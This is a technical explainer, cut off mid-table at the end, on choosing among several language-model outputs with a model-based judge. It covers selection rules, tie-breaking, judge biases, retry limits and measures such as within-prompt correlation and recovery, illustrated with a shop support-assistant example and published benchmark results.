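# Selecting Among Candidate Outputs with a Model-Based Judge: How Selection Amplifies Bias and How to Limit Retries

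## What these systems do and where the judge sits

With the usual randomness in its sampling, a language model seldom writes the same answer twice, and some of its answers are better than others. Many systems therefore generate more than one answer and use a second model to decide which one the user sees. Best-of-n sampling, rejection sampling and reranking are versions of this practice. It leaves the model that writes the answers unchanged, but it requires extra computation at the moment of use, and the quality of what the user receives depends on both models.

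### Two designs

A customer asks a shop's support assistant whether they can return an opened headset they bought 35 days ago. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, and after that only if the item is faulty. The model that writes the assistant's replies is the *generator*, and each complete reply it writes is a *candidate*.

One design, *best-of-n*, draws several candidates at once. With n equal to 4, the generator writes four replies, a second model (the *judge*) scores each from 1 to 10, and the system sends the reply with the top score. The *selection rule* is the procedure that turns the judge's outputs into one returned answer, which here means sending the highest-scoring reply.

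In the other design, the system generates a single reply, which the judge accepts or rejects. After a rejection, the system can *redraw*, sampling a fresh reply from the customer's original message, or *repair*, giving the rejected reply back to the generator, usually with the judge's objections, and asking for a revision. Because the judge may never accept a reply, designers set a *retry limit*, the maximum number of further attempts before the system sends something anyway, declines to answer, or passes the customer to a person.

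The customer needs a reply that states the returns policy correctly. That correctness is the reply's *true quality*, which the shop can measure only against a reference, such as labels from experienced support staff. The judge's score approximates it. Suppose two of the four replies state the policy correctly and score 7 and 8, while a long, warm one promises a refund the shop does not give and scores 9. The customer receives the false promise, even though the selection rule worked as designed.

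### Kinds of judge, and the two jobs

Developers most often use a prompted language model as the judge. This is a general-purpose model whose prompt contains instructions, the candidate, and perhaps a scoring guide. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sorts such judges by input and output. The input can be one candidate, a pair, or a longer list. The output can be a score for each candidate, a ranking, or a selection of one or more winners. A prompted judge needs no additional training, and a developer can change its criteria by editing the prompt. It can also write out its reasons, which a repair loop needs.

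A trained reward model returns only a number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual recipe. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then take a pretrained language model, replace its final output layer with one that produces a single score r, and train it so that score differences predict people's choices:

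P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer A, and a lead of 2 points to 88%. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both changes no prediction, and a score of 3.2 has no meaning by itself. The scores are still enough to pick the best of four replies, but to decide whether a single reply is good enough to send, somebody has to find a passing mark from labeled examples.

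An executable test runs the candidate instead of reading it. Programmers use unit tests, which feed a program known inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, and mathematicians use proof checkers. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) count a proof checker as an exact judge, since a proof that passes is correct. They class unit tests as imperfect, like model judges, because wrong programs can pass them. Unit tests can also reject correct programs. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the test suites of CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. For 35 of 122 problems, some of these solutions failed. But the length or polish of the code doesn't affect a test's result, whereas any feature of the text can affect a model judge's score.

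No one can run a test on a reply about a headset. Simple rules can sometimes substitute for a test, but they are brittle. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (Venktesh, Rathee and Anand, 2025) gives the example of a rule that fails to treat "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as the same answer. Model judges are therefore appealing for most of what people ask language models to do.

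Any of these judges can do two jobs, which Stroebl and colleagues call ranking and verification. Ranking compares the candidates with one another and always produces a winner, even if all four replies are wrong. Verification checks each candidate separately against a standard, so it can leave the system with nothing to send. A judge may be good at one job and poor at the other. For example, a judge that scores every reply between 7 and 9 might rank them well, but if the passing mark were 6, it would accept them all.

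### Coverage and selection

Best-of-n succeeds only if the generator writes a good candidate and the system then picks it. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes this as a product:

P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(the system selects a correct one, given that one exists)

*Coverage* is the probability that at least one candidate is correct. If each independent draw for a single prompt is correct with probability p, coverage after n draws is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The same formula applies to open-ended answers once someone defines what counts as correct or good enough.

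Suppose the support assistant gets the policy right in half of its drafts. Four drafts give a coverage of 1 − 0.5^4, or about 94%. If the judge picks a correct reply 80% of the time when there is one, the system succeeds on 0.94 × 0.80, or 75%, of such messages, up from 50% with a single draft. Choosing at random among the four drafts succeeds 50% of the time, the same as sending the first draft. Random choice therefore selects a correct reply in 50/94, or 53%, of the cases where one exists, and the judge has to beat that rate. If it does worse, the shop pays for four drafts and a judge and gets worse replies than it would from one draft.

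Applying the formula to an average success rate overstates coverage when prompts differ in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, solves problems from MATH, a collection of competition-style mathematics problems, 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. Iyengar puts the real figure at 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems in the sample.

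With enough draws, coverage becomes nearly complete, but the system can still return wrong answers to many problems. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 answers for each of the same 128 problems, and coverage reached 98%, meaning that 126 problems had at least one correct answer. In Iyengar's analysis of those samples, majority voting, which uses no judge and returns the most common final answer, stayed near 43% accuracy, or about 55 problems. It returned a wrong answer to more than half of the problems that the generator had solved at least once.

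Adding a judge did not close the gap between coverage and accuracy. Brown and colleagues compared plain majority voting with two rules based on a reward model, one that takes the top-scored answer and one that takes a vote weighted by score. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the largest accuracy gain from any of the three rules was from 40.50% to 41.41%. That rule's chance of selecting a correct answer when one existed fell from 49% to 42%, which offset nearly all of the gain in coverage. The new coverage comes from problems on which perhaps one sample in a hundred or fewer is right. A vote cannot favor an answer that rare, though a judge could in principle. The researchers read 105 chains of reasoning behind correct answers to easier, grade-school problems and found more than 90% of them sound, so a better judge would have had sound reasoning to detect.

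By contrast, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source software projects, the same team raised the share of issues solved from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The same tests chose and graded the answers, so a correct attempt was selected whenever there was one. A model judge can pick a wrong answer even when a correct one is available, so a coverage curve alone overstates how many issues a system with such a judge will solve.

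Part of a judge's error is noise, which is as likely to help one candidate as another. The rest is *judge bias*, a systematic preference for some feature beyond what that feature adds to true quality. Four kinds recur:

- Length bias favors longer answers beyond what their extra content is worth.
- Style bias favors surface features such as headings, polish or a confident tone.
- Position bias makes the verdict depend on the order in which the judge sees the candidates; Li and colleagues note that reordering alone can change a ranking.
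- Self-preference bias raises the score of text that the judge itself, or a close relative of it, wrote.

A bias of this sort distorts reported scores in ordinary grading, but in best-of-n it affects which output the user reads. With more candidates, the judge is more likely to find one that the bias favors.

### Origins

The method grew out of work on training models from human preferences. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, 64,832 of them in the released data, and trained a reward model to predict which summary people would choose. They mainly used it for reinforcement learning, adjusting the generator until its summaries scored higher, but they also used it to pick the best of N sampled summaries. The trained models had learned to write longer summaries, and controlling for length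 lowered the rate at which people preferred them to human-written ones by about 5 percentage points.

A year later, selection outperformed reinforcement learning in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references, sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers, and kept the one a reward model ranked highest. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the same model without selection 68% of the time. With reinforcement learning against the same reward model instead of selection, the figure was 58%. The researchers suggest that many attempts may help simply by using more computation, and also because the system can visit far more web pages and evaluate what it found with hindsight. These comparisons measured human preference, so they support best-of-n as a way to produce answers people like but are weaker evidence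 about factual accuracy.

Repair loops such as *Self-Refine* (2023) came next. *Self-Refine* uses separate prompts to have one language model write a first answer, criticize it, and rewrite it in light of the criticism. The loop repeats until it meets a stopping condition, and it needs no training. Because the same model generates and judges the answer, any blind spot in the writing may recur in the checking.

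### Products and agents in 2025 and 2026

Coding tools quickly adopted the parallel design because several software agents can work on copies of one codebase without interfering with each other. Cursor's *New Coding Model and Agent Interface*, the changelog for version 2.0 of its code editor, announced support for up to eight agents on a single prompt. Version 2.2, which TestingCatalog covered on December 10, 2025, added a judge. Once all the agents have finished, the judge picks a winner and, according to Cursor, adds a comment explaining the choice. The programmer can overrule this recommendation, but there is no such safeguard when a support assistant answers customers directly.

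All Hands AI, which develops the coding agent OpenHands, uses a system that discards code changes that fail tests, then submits the remaining change that a critic model scores highest. On SWE-bench Verified, another set of real bug reports, going from one attempt to five with this system raised the share of issues solved from 60.6% to 66.4%. Selection can also happen among lines of reasoning that the user doesn't see. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* quotes Anthropic on experiments that sampled several independent thought processes and chose among them by vote, by a second copy of the model, or by a learned scorer.

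Anthropic sells the repair design as a feature of its hosted agents. According to the documentation, *Define outcomes*, a developer writes a rubric of explicit criteria, and a grader checks the agent's work against it and explains what passed and what failed. The agent then revises its work. The cap is 3 iterations by default and can be raised to 20. The grader works in a separate context window so that the agent's choices do not influence it, but this does not reduce self-preference if the same model fills both roles.

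The uses range from checkable work to matters of taste. In *Outcomes*, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) build a loop in which the grader opens every web address cited in a research brief and checks every quotation. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes Spiral, a writing product that scores each draft against editorial principles and the user's voice and returns only drafts that pass. Someone can check a quotation against its source, but it is much harder to separate a judgment about voice from the judge's biases.

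Developers who build their own systems can get both designs from one library. DSPy's *Output Refinement* documents BestOfN, which redraws, and Refine, which feeds automatically generated criticism into the next attempt. Both stop at the first answer whose score reaches a threshold, or after N attempts. N includes the original answer, so N = 3 allows two retries. If no answer reaches the threshold, BestOfN returns the one with the highest score. One of the library's own examples uses a judge that outputs only 1 for "factual" and 0 for "not factual". If such a judge rejects all three answers, they tie at zero, and the user receives an answer that the judge marked as not factual.

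## How the judge's scores decide which answer is returned

The answer the user receives depends on the selection rule as well as the judge's scores. Two rules can return different answers from the same candidates and judge, and can require very different amounts of computation.

### Six rules, four replies

Here are the support assistant's four replies about the headset again, in the order drawn, with their scores out of 10.

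| Reply | What it tells the customer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | States the policy correctly but curtly | 7 |
| B | Warmly promises a refund the shop does not give | 9 |
| C | States the policy correctly and explains the exception for faulty items | 8 |
| D | Suggests looking at the website | 4 |

The highest-score rule returns B, as before, and needs one judge call per candidate, or n calls.

A threshold rule accepts every reply that scores at or above a passing mark. With the mark at 7, replies A, B and C all pass, so the system needs another way to choose among them. It can check the replies in the order drawn and stop at the first that passes, as DSPy's BestOfN does. In this example, it would send A after a single call. It can also pick at random from the accepted replies, in which case the customer gets the false promise one time in three.

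In pairwise selection, the judge reads two candidates side by side and names the better one. A candidate's *Borda count* is its total number of wins over all pairs. The usual definition, which *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025) applies to judges' rankings, awards n − r points to the candidate ranked r-th of n. That equals its number of wins if the comparisons fit a single ranking. Suppose reading B next to C exposes the contradiction about the refund, so the judge picks C, and the other five comparisons follow the scores. C then has three wins, B two, A one and D none, and the customer gets C. The direct comparison of B and C changes the result, because wins computed from the four separate scores would have put B first again.

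Comparing all pairs of n candidates takes n(n − 1)/2 calls to the judge. The verdicts can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which leaves a tie. Because each candidate's points depend on which others it is compared with, adding a candidate can change which of the others wins, even if the new one could never win.

A knockout tournament among n candidates needs only n − 1 comparisons, since each one eliminates a candidate. With four candidates, for example, B beats A, C beats D, and C beats B in the final. However, a single wrong comparison can eliminate the best candidate. If the better candidate has an independent 80% chance of winning each comparison, the best of four wins both its matches 64% of the time, and the best of eight wins all three 51% of the time. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, ran knockouts among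 eight candidates and found that strong candidates were seldom eliminated early.

In listwise choice, the judge receives all n candidates in one prompt and picks the best. This takes one call, but the prompt gets longer as n grows, and the result can depend on the order of the candidates.

Soft best-of-n also starts from separate scores, but it draws the winner at random, with the odds tilted toward high scores. Candidate i, with score s(i), comes back with probability

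P(i) = exp(λ·s(i)) / [exp(λ·s(1)) + … + exp(λ·s(n))]

With λ = 1, the customer gets B 66% of the time, C 24%, A 9% and D less than 1%. With λ = 0.5, the figures are 49%, 29%, 18% and 4%. At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches always returning the highest-scoring candidate. A designer can use λ to limit how closely the system follows a judge with known faults. The right setting depends on the judge and on n.

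The effect of a given λ depends on how the formula uses it and on the score scale. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which introduced the rule, divides the score by λ, so a small λ there means strict selection. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) multiplies the score by λ, as the formula above does. If the judge scored the same replies 70, 90, 80 and 40 out of 100, λ = 1 in the formula above would return B almost every time.

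| Rule | Judge calls | n = 4 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | n | 4 | 16 |
| Threshold, stopping at the first pass | 1 to n | 1–4 | 1–16 |
| Soft best-of-n | n | 4 | 16 |
| All pairs (Borda) | n(n − 1)/2 | 6 | 120 |
| Knockout | n − 1 | 3 | 15 |
| Listwise | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the figures for all pairs and for the knockout.

### When the top score is shared

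The four replies in the table all had different scores, but real judges often give tied scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Two responses to the same prompt had identical scores in 67% of comparisons. For 99% of prompts, at least two responses shared the top score, so a random tie-break made the final choice in nearly every case.

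In Landesberg's example, four candidates have true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, one is chosen at random, and the expected quality is their average, 0.74, compared with 0.90 for the best candidate.

Published set-ups break ties differently. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) defines best-of-n with a uniform random choice among the top-scoring candidates. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the judge gives whole-number scores from 0 to 100, and ties go to the candidate generated first.

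When candidates tie, returning the first one drawn is reproducible and on average as good as picking at random, provided all the candidates are independent draws from one generator with one prompt. This no longer holds when the order carries information about the candidates. If a system lists two models' answers one after the other, the first model wins every tie between them. If the draws run in parallel and "first" means first to finish, shorter answers win the ties.

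Breaking ties by returning the shortest answer favors brevity, and whether that helps depends on the judge. Suppose the judge adds one point for every 100 words, whatever they contain, and gives replies of 60 and 160 words the same score of 8. Without the length bonus, they would have scored 7.4 and 6.4, so the shorter one is better. If the judge has no length bias, this reason for choosing the shorter reply no longer applies, and the rule would tend to return the reply that leaves out the exception for faulty items. Whichever tie-break rule a system uses, its log should record how often answers tie for the top score, because the rule picks the answer in those cases.

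### Getting finer scores out of the same judge

Many ties come from rounding. When a language model writes a score, it first assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a typical judge keeps only the most likely one. Suppose the judge puts 60% on "8" and 40% on "7" for reply A, and 60% on "8" and 40% on "9" for reply C. Both replies get an 8. Weighting each score by its probability instead gives expected scores of 7.6 for A and 8.4 for C, which breaks the tie.

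Another method is to run the judge several times and average the scores. With K independent runs, the variance of the average is proportional to 1/K. Averaging doesn't reduce bias, because a judge that overrates warm replies does so in every run.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, combine both methods with a third, which is to split the question into separate criteria. Their judge reads two attempts at a task and scores each on a 20-level scale, written in letters so that the program can read the probability of each level. The score of an attempt is the expected value averaged over C criteria and K repetitions:

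R = (1 / CK) · Σ (over criteria) Σ (over repetitions) Σ (over levels) p(level) · value(level)

The tests used Terminal-Bench V2, a set of long command-line tasks for software agents, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. They measured how often a successful attempt scored higher than a failed attempt at the same task. Increasing the number of score tokens from 1 to 20 raised this rate from 73.1% to 77.5%. Increasing the number of repetitions from 1 to 16 raised it from 74.7% to about the same level, so the two gains overlap and cannot be added together. The judge was also asked separately whether the attempt met the specification, whether the output had the right format, and whether the logs were free of errors. Any one of these criteria alone gave 75.2% to 76.4%, and all three together gave 78.3%.

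Two attempts at speeding up a database query show how finer scores affect ties. One attempt was correct, and the other failed, having never checked its result against the original database. Over 100 runs, a judge with a plain 1–5 scale preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. With expected scores on the same scale, the judge was right 69 times and wrong 31 times, and with 20 levels it was right 77 times and wrong 23 times. Breaking the 88 ties at random would have brought the plain judge to about 56 correct choices, so finer scores added information here, although they also turned some ties into errors.

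Random tie-breaking also affects how to read the other results. Some providers don't release token probabilities, so the team had GPT-5.5 write out its reasoning and passed that to Gemini for the final score. With one run, this two-model judge was right on 80.1% of pairs, against 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores. But the test counts ties as misses, because the correct attempt must score strictly higher, and GPT-5.5's scores tied on 10.9% of pairs. Breaking those ties at random would have raised GPT-5.5 to about 80.4% without a second model, so the finer scores had no clear advantage for selection in that test.

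The best-of-n gains are real but smaller than the coverage would allow:

| Benchmark and candidates | Average attempt | Selected attempt | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2, five by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, one each by three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

On Terminal-Bench, the judge captured 3.4 of the 9.0 points available. On SWE-bench Verified, it captured 2.1 of 8.3. Always submitting the attempt by Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the three models, would have scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified without a judge.

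For larger pools, Kwok and colleagues propose a schedule that needs fewer comparisons than judging all pairs. They arrange the N candidates in a random ring and compare each with its neighbors, which takes N comparisons and shows each candidate once in first position and once in second. The k candidates that do best become pivots, and the judge then compares every candidate only with the pivots. The full schedule takes at most N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, or 74 instead of 190 for 20 candidates and 3 pivots. In a test with 20 attempts per task, where an average attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time, judging all pairs gave 67.4% accuracy with 13,111 comparisons across the benchmark, while using three pivots gave 66.2% with 4,723.

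Guan and Du's tournament also supports using separate criteria. Each criterion has its own judge, which votes for one of the two candidates or abstains. Eight candidates require seven matches, so with five criteria and each pair judged in both orders, the tournament takes 7 × 5 × 2 = 70 calls. The method beat majority voting, a reward model, and accept-or-reject votes on the same criteria in 14 of 15 combinations of generator and task. A general pairwise judge given the same number of calls did worse than the separate criteria.

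A developer can also ask the judge to use a wider scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences on four scales. After conversion to a 1–7 scale, the average error was 0.44 points for the finer scales (0–1 and 0–100) and 0.55 for the coarser ones. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of scale. The gain from finer scales was modest and was measured on short sentences with human ratings. A judge may also leave most of a wide scale unused, as the GPT-5 judge did in Landesberg's benchmark.

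### Comparing in pairs: order and style

Direct comparison also eliminates most ties, and in Landesberg's matched test it picked the better of two responses more often than separate scores did. Kwok and colleagues report that on AIME, a mathematics competition, selecting by separate scores raised accuracy from 71.5% to 83.3%, while an earlier pairwise method reached 86.0% and their own reached 90.0%. But comparison may add little when the scorer is already good. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a strong grader that scored each proof separately beat both all-pairs and knockout selection at every number of candidates tested.

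Pairwise verdicts are also subject to position bias. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected more than 150,000 judgments from 15 models and found that the bias was not due to chance, varied widely between judges and tasks, and depended strongly on the quality gap between the two answers. Guan and Du note that it is worst when the answers are close in quality. Candidates in best-of-n normally are, because one generator wrote them all.

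Judging each pair in both orders is therefore worth twice as many judge calls when a single verdict has large consequences, as in a knockout or a choice between two finalists. When each candidate appears in many comparisons, showing it first in half of them and second in the other half takes fewer calls, as in the ring. Neither method is needed when the judge scores each candidate separately.

The judge's results from the two orders can be combined in different ways. Guan and Du keep a verdict if both orders agree and otherwise pick at random, which discards the judge's confidence in each order. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares this kind of late combination with early averaging, which averages the judge's probabilities over both orders before taking a verdict. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, as the judge, early averaging raised accuracy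 from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench, a test set for reward models. If the judge slightly favors one answer in one order and strongly favors the same answer in the other, early averaging gives a clear verdict.

Swapping the order of the answers does not correct a judge's bias toward certain styles. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answer that a judge had liked less to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the answers directly, and in 9% when it scored them separately. In another test, the answers followed all their instructions equally well, so a tie was the correct verdict. Separate scores tied on 85% to 93% of these pairs, but direct comparison produced ties on only 2% to 7%, even with "tie" as an option. All four judges were open models from 2024, so the rates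 may not carry over to current ones.

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern for wordiness and an authoritative tone. As a remedy, it proposes having the judge reason about each answer on its own before comparing the two.

These findings are consistent with each other if comparing candidates makes the judge give more weight to whichever difference is easiest to see. Between two proofs, that may be the faulty step, and between replies B and C it was the refund. If all four replies had stated the policy correctly, the easiest difference to see would have been warmth, and the warmest reply would probably have won. Pairwise selection therefore suits tasks where candidates differ in substance that can be checked. When they differ mainly in tone, scoring each one separately is safer, and a tie may be the right result.

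### With many candidates, only the top of the scale counts

As n grows, highest-score selection depends on less and less of the judge's behavior. Suppose the assistant wrote thousands of replies to one message, and they scored as follows.

| Score band | Share of all replies | Share correct within the band |
|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 40% |
| Middle | 50% | 76% |
| Low | 40% | 20% |

Half of all the replies are correct. The high band does worse than the middle one because it contains the warm false promises.

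Treat each band as a single score, with ties broken at random. All n replies fall in the low band with probability 0.4^n, and all fall in the low or middle band with probability 0.9^n. The best score drawn is therefore low with probability 0.4^n, middle with probability 0.9^n − 0.4^n, and high with probability 1 − 0.9^n. The chance of returning a correct reply is

0.20 × 0.4^n + 0.76 × (0.9^n − 0.4^n) + 0.40 × (1 − 0.9^n)

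Both powers shrink to zero as n grows, which leaves 0.40, the share of correct replies in the top band. Iyengar proves more generally that, with independent draws and random tie-breaks, the accuracy of highest-score selection approaches the share of correct candidates at the highest score that ever occurs, regardless of how the judge ranks lower-scoring candidates.

If the threshold rule picks at random among replies in the middle and high bands, accuracy approaches a different limit, the judge's *acceptance precision*. This is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, here 42 out of 60, or 70%.

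| n | Highest score | Random choice among accepted replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 42% |
| 4 | 62% | 68% |
| 16 | 47% | 70% |
| 64 | 40% | 70% |

With sixteen draws, returning the highest-scoring reply does worse than returning the first one, even though the judge performs reasonably well on average. Given one correct and one wrong reply, the judge scores the correct one higher 56% of the time, ties them 29% of the time, and scores the wrong one higher 15% of the time.

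Which rule works better on a real task depends on the judge. Iyengar tested selection by Weaver, a score that combines many judges and reward models, on answers from Llama-3.1-70B. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, taking the answer with the top score gave 86% to 93% accuracy, while choosing among answers that a judge accepted gave about 81%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, taking the top score gave about 43%, while accepting answers with a single judge call gave 46% to 49%. On SWE-bench Verified issues, choosing the attempt that a model judge scored highest beat every threshold tested when there were two or more attempts.

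Average accuracy on pairs can overstate how often a judge picks the best candidate, even from a handful, because the best one has to beat all its rivals. A judge that gets each pair right 90% of the time ranks the correct answer above six wrong ones only 53% of the time if its errors are independent. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports that judges of research agents did worse when they had to pick the one verified run from a set with four to seven flawed alternatives than when they scored it against a single alternative.

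The top of the scale is also hard to measure, since few candidates in a labeled sample score that high. Iyengar used such samples to forecast the results of highest-score selection on SWE-bench Verified, and the forecast was about 5 points too high. Replacing the observed extremes of the score distribution with those of a bell curve made the forecast 7 points too low.

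## Testing whether the judge can choose within one prompt

A selection rule helps only if the judge can tell better answers from worse answers to the same prompt. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of papers on language generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a model judge explicitly validated it against human judgment. A common check is to collect answers to many prompts, have people rate them, and compute one overall correlation between the ratings and the judge's scores. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) used a correlation of at least 0.80 as its first test of 54 judges. Thirty-six passed, and 27 of those also passed a second test of agreement with human raters. A judge can pass a correlation test like the first one and still be poor at best-of-n selection.

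### What an overall correlation mixes together

Suppose the shop's staff rate two replies to each of two messages. One message asks about opening hours, which the assistant handles well, and the other is the headset question, which it handles badly.

| Message | Reply | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Opening hours | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Headset | 1 | 3 | 2 |
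| Headset | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.95, yet best-of-2 would return the worse reply both times. The judge's scores reflect how easy each message is, which doesn't help in choosing between two replies to the same message.

Each number splits into a prompt average and a candidate deviation. For candidate i to prompt x:

judge's score s(x, i) = average score for x + d(x, i)

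true quality q(x, i) = average quality for x + e(x, i)

Selection depends only on d, because adding the same amount to every score for one prompt leaves the winner unchanged. The overall correlation depends on both parts:

r(overall) = √(B_s · B_q) · r(between) + √(W_s · W_q) · r(within)

Here B_s and B_q are the shares of the variance in scores and in quality that lie between prompts, and W_s and W_q are the shares within prompts. r(between) is the correlation of the prompt averages, and r(within) is the correlation of the deviations d and e. In the shop's table, 97% of the variance in each column lies between the two messages, so the formula gives 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × (−1), or about 0.95. When prompts differ a lot in difficulty, r(within) hardly affects the result.

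### Measures that match the decision

The *within-prompt correlation*, r(within), is the correlation between scores and labels after subtracting each prompt's average score and average label. The *tie rate* is the share of candidate pairs for the same prompt that receive identical scores. *Top-1 accuracy* is how often the selected candidate is the best one, with ties for the top score broken at random.

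*Recovery* divides the judge's gain over random choice by the gain that perfect selection would bring:

recovery = (judge's choices − random choices) / (perfect choices − random choices)

Each term is true quality averaged over all prompts before the division. A judge that performs at chance has a recovery of 0%, a perfect judge has 100%, and a judge that favors bad answers can have a negative recovery.

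For the same four candidates, worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random choice averages 0.7425, so always choosing the best would gain 0.1575. If the judge ties all four, recovery is 0% and top-1 accuracy is 25%. If it ties only the best two at the top, the expected result is 0.80, so recovery is 0.0575/0.1575, or 37%, and top-1 accuracy is 50%. If it picks the candidate worth 0.70, recovery is −27%.

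Top-1 accuracy treats every miss the same, even when the runner-up is worth 0.89 and choosing it loses almost no value. Recovery weights each miss by the value lost, so it is the better guide to whether selection is worth paying for.

The formula also works with pass/fail labels. For the support assistant, selection raised the success rate from 50% to 75%, and coverage was 94%, so the judge recovered 25/44, or 57%, of the available gain. By the same measure, the judge that Kwok and colleagues tested recovered 38% on Terminal-Bench V2 and 25% on SWE-bench Verified.

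### Moderate agreement, weak selection

Landesberg measured the gap between agreement and selection on the GPT-5 scores described earlier. Each of the 5,000 prompts had four candidates: two from Llama-3.3-70B, one from the same model under a different system prompt, and one from the larger Llama-405B. The reference was a quality score between 0 and 1 supplied with the released data.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
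|---|---|---|
| Overall correlation | 0.47 | |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 | 0.23–0.30 |
| Tie rate | 66.5% | |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% | 30.9–32.3% |
| Recovery | 21.0% | 18.9–23.3% |

Choosing at random would find the best of four candidates 25% of the time, so the judge added less than 7 percentage points. When the judge gave two candidates different scores, it favored the better one 67.6% of the time.

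Between-prompt differences accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference. The within-prompt term of the formula is therefore √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or 0.06. The remaining 0.41 of the overall correlation comes from agreement about which prompts drew good answers.

Easy comparisons inflate these figures further. The data also contain a fifth, deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, which Landesberg left out of the main analysis. Including it raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the four realistic candidates apart.

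Five other judges scored a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

These five judges ranked in the same order by overall correlation as by recovery, so overall correlation was a fair way to rank judges on one fixed set of prompts and candidates. But a higher overall correlation on one set than on another doesn't imply higher recovery. On a set of MATH problems, where 70% of the variance in correctness lies within prompts, an overall correlation of 0.38 went with a recovery of 30%. In a test that used GPT-5.2's scores as the reference, GPT-4.1-nano had an overall correlation of 0.49 and a recovery of 2%.

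Recovery in the table stays close to the within-prompt correlation. The two are equal if scores and quality both follow bell curves and no scores tie, because the top-scoring candidate's expected quality gain over the average is then the within-prompt correlation times the best candidate's expected gain. Ties and irregular errors make them differ. Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 becomes practically useful at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4, but that figure comes from this one benchmark, and recovery is just as easy to compute from the same labels.

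Recalibrating the judge doesn't help. Landesberg fitted a curve for each of the five judges that converts its scores to the reference scale without changing their order. The overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, while recovery fell by 0.3 points. Because the order stays the same, so does the top-scoring candidate, except when there are ties. A developer who tunes a judge this way will therefore see a better validation figure even though the judge is picking the same answers.

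### Pairwise judging helped with two candidates but not reliably with four

Because so many separate scores tied, Landesberg tested whether GPT-5 could distinguish the candidates by comparing them directly. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison reduced the tie rate from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores had tied although the reference preferred one response. The pairwise judge chose a response in 97.9% of these pairs and was right in 78.5%. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% when the difference in quality was small to 94.1% when it was large. The judge could therefore detect many differences that did not appear in its separate scores.

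About 500 of the 7,000 pairs contain a normal response and the deliberately unhelpful one. The judge got nearly all of these right, which raises both recovery figures. Both figures are also for best-of-2, which is easier than best-of-4.

The evidence for four candidates is mixed. On 3,741 prompts, recovery was 51.3% when counting pairwise wins and 20.7% when using separate scores. But hardly any of those prompts had all six comparisons, so Landesberg treats the result as exploratory. In two smaller tests that included every comparison, pairwise judging did worse than separate scoring.

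| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, all pairs | Tokens, separate scores | Tokens, all pairs |
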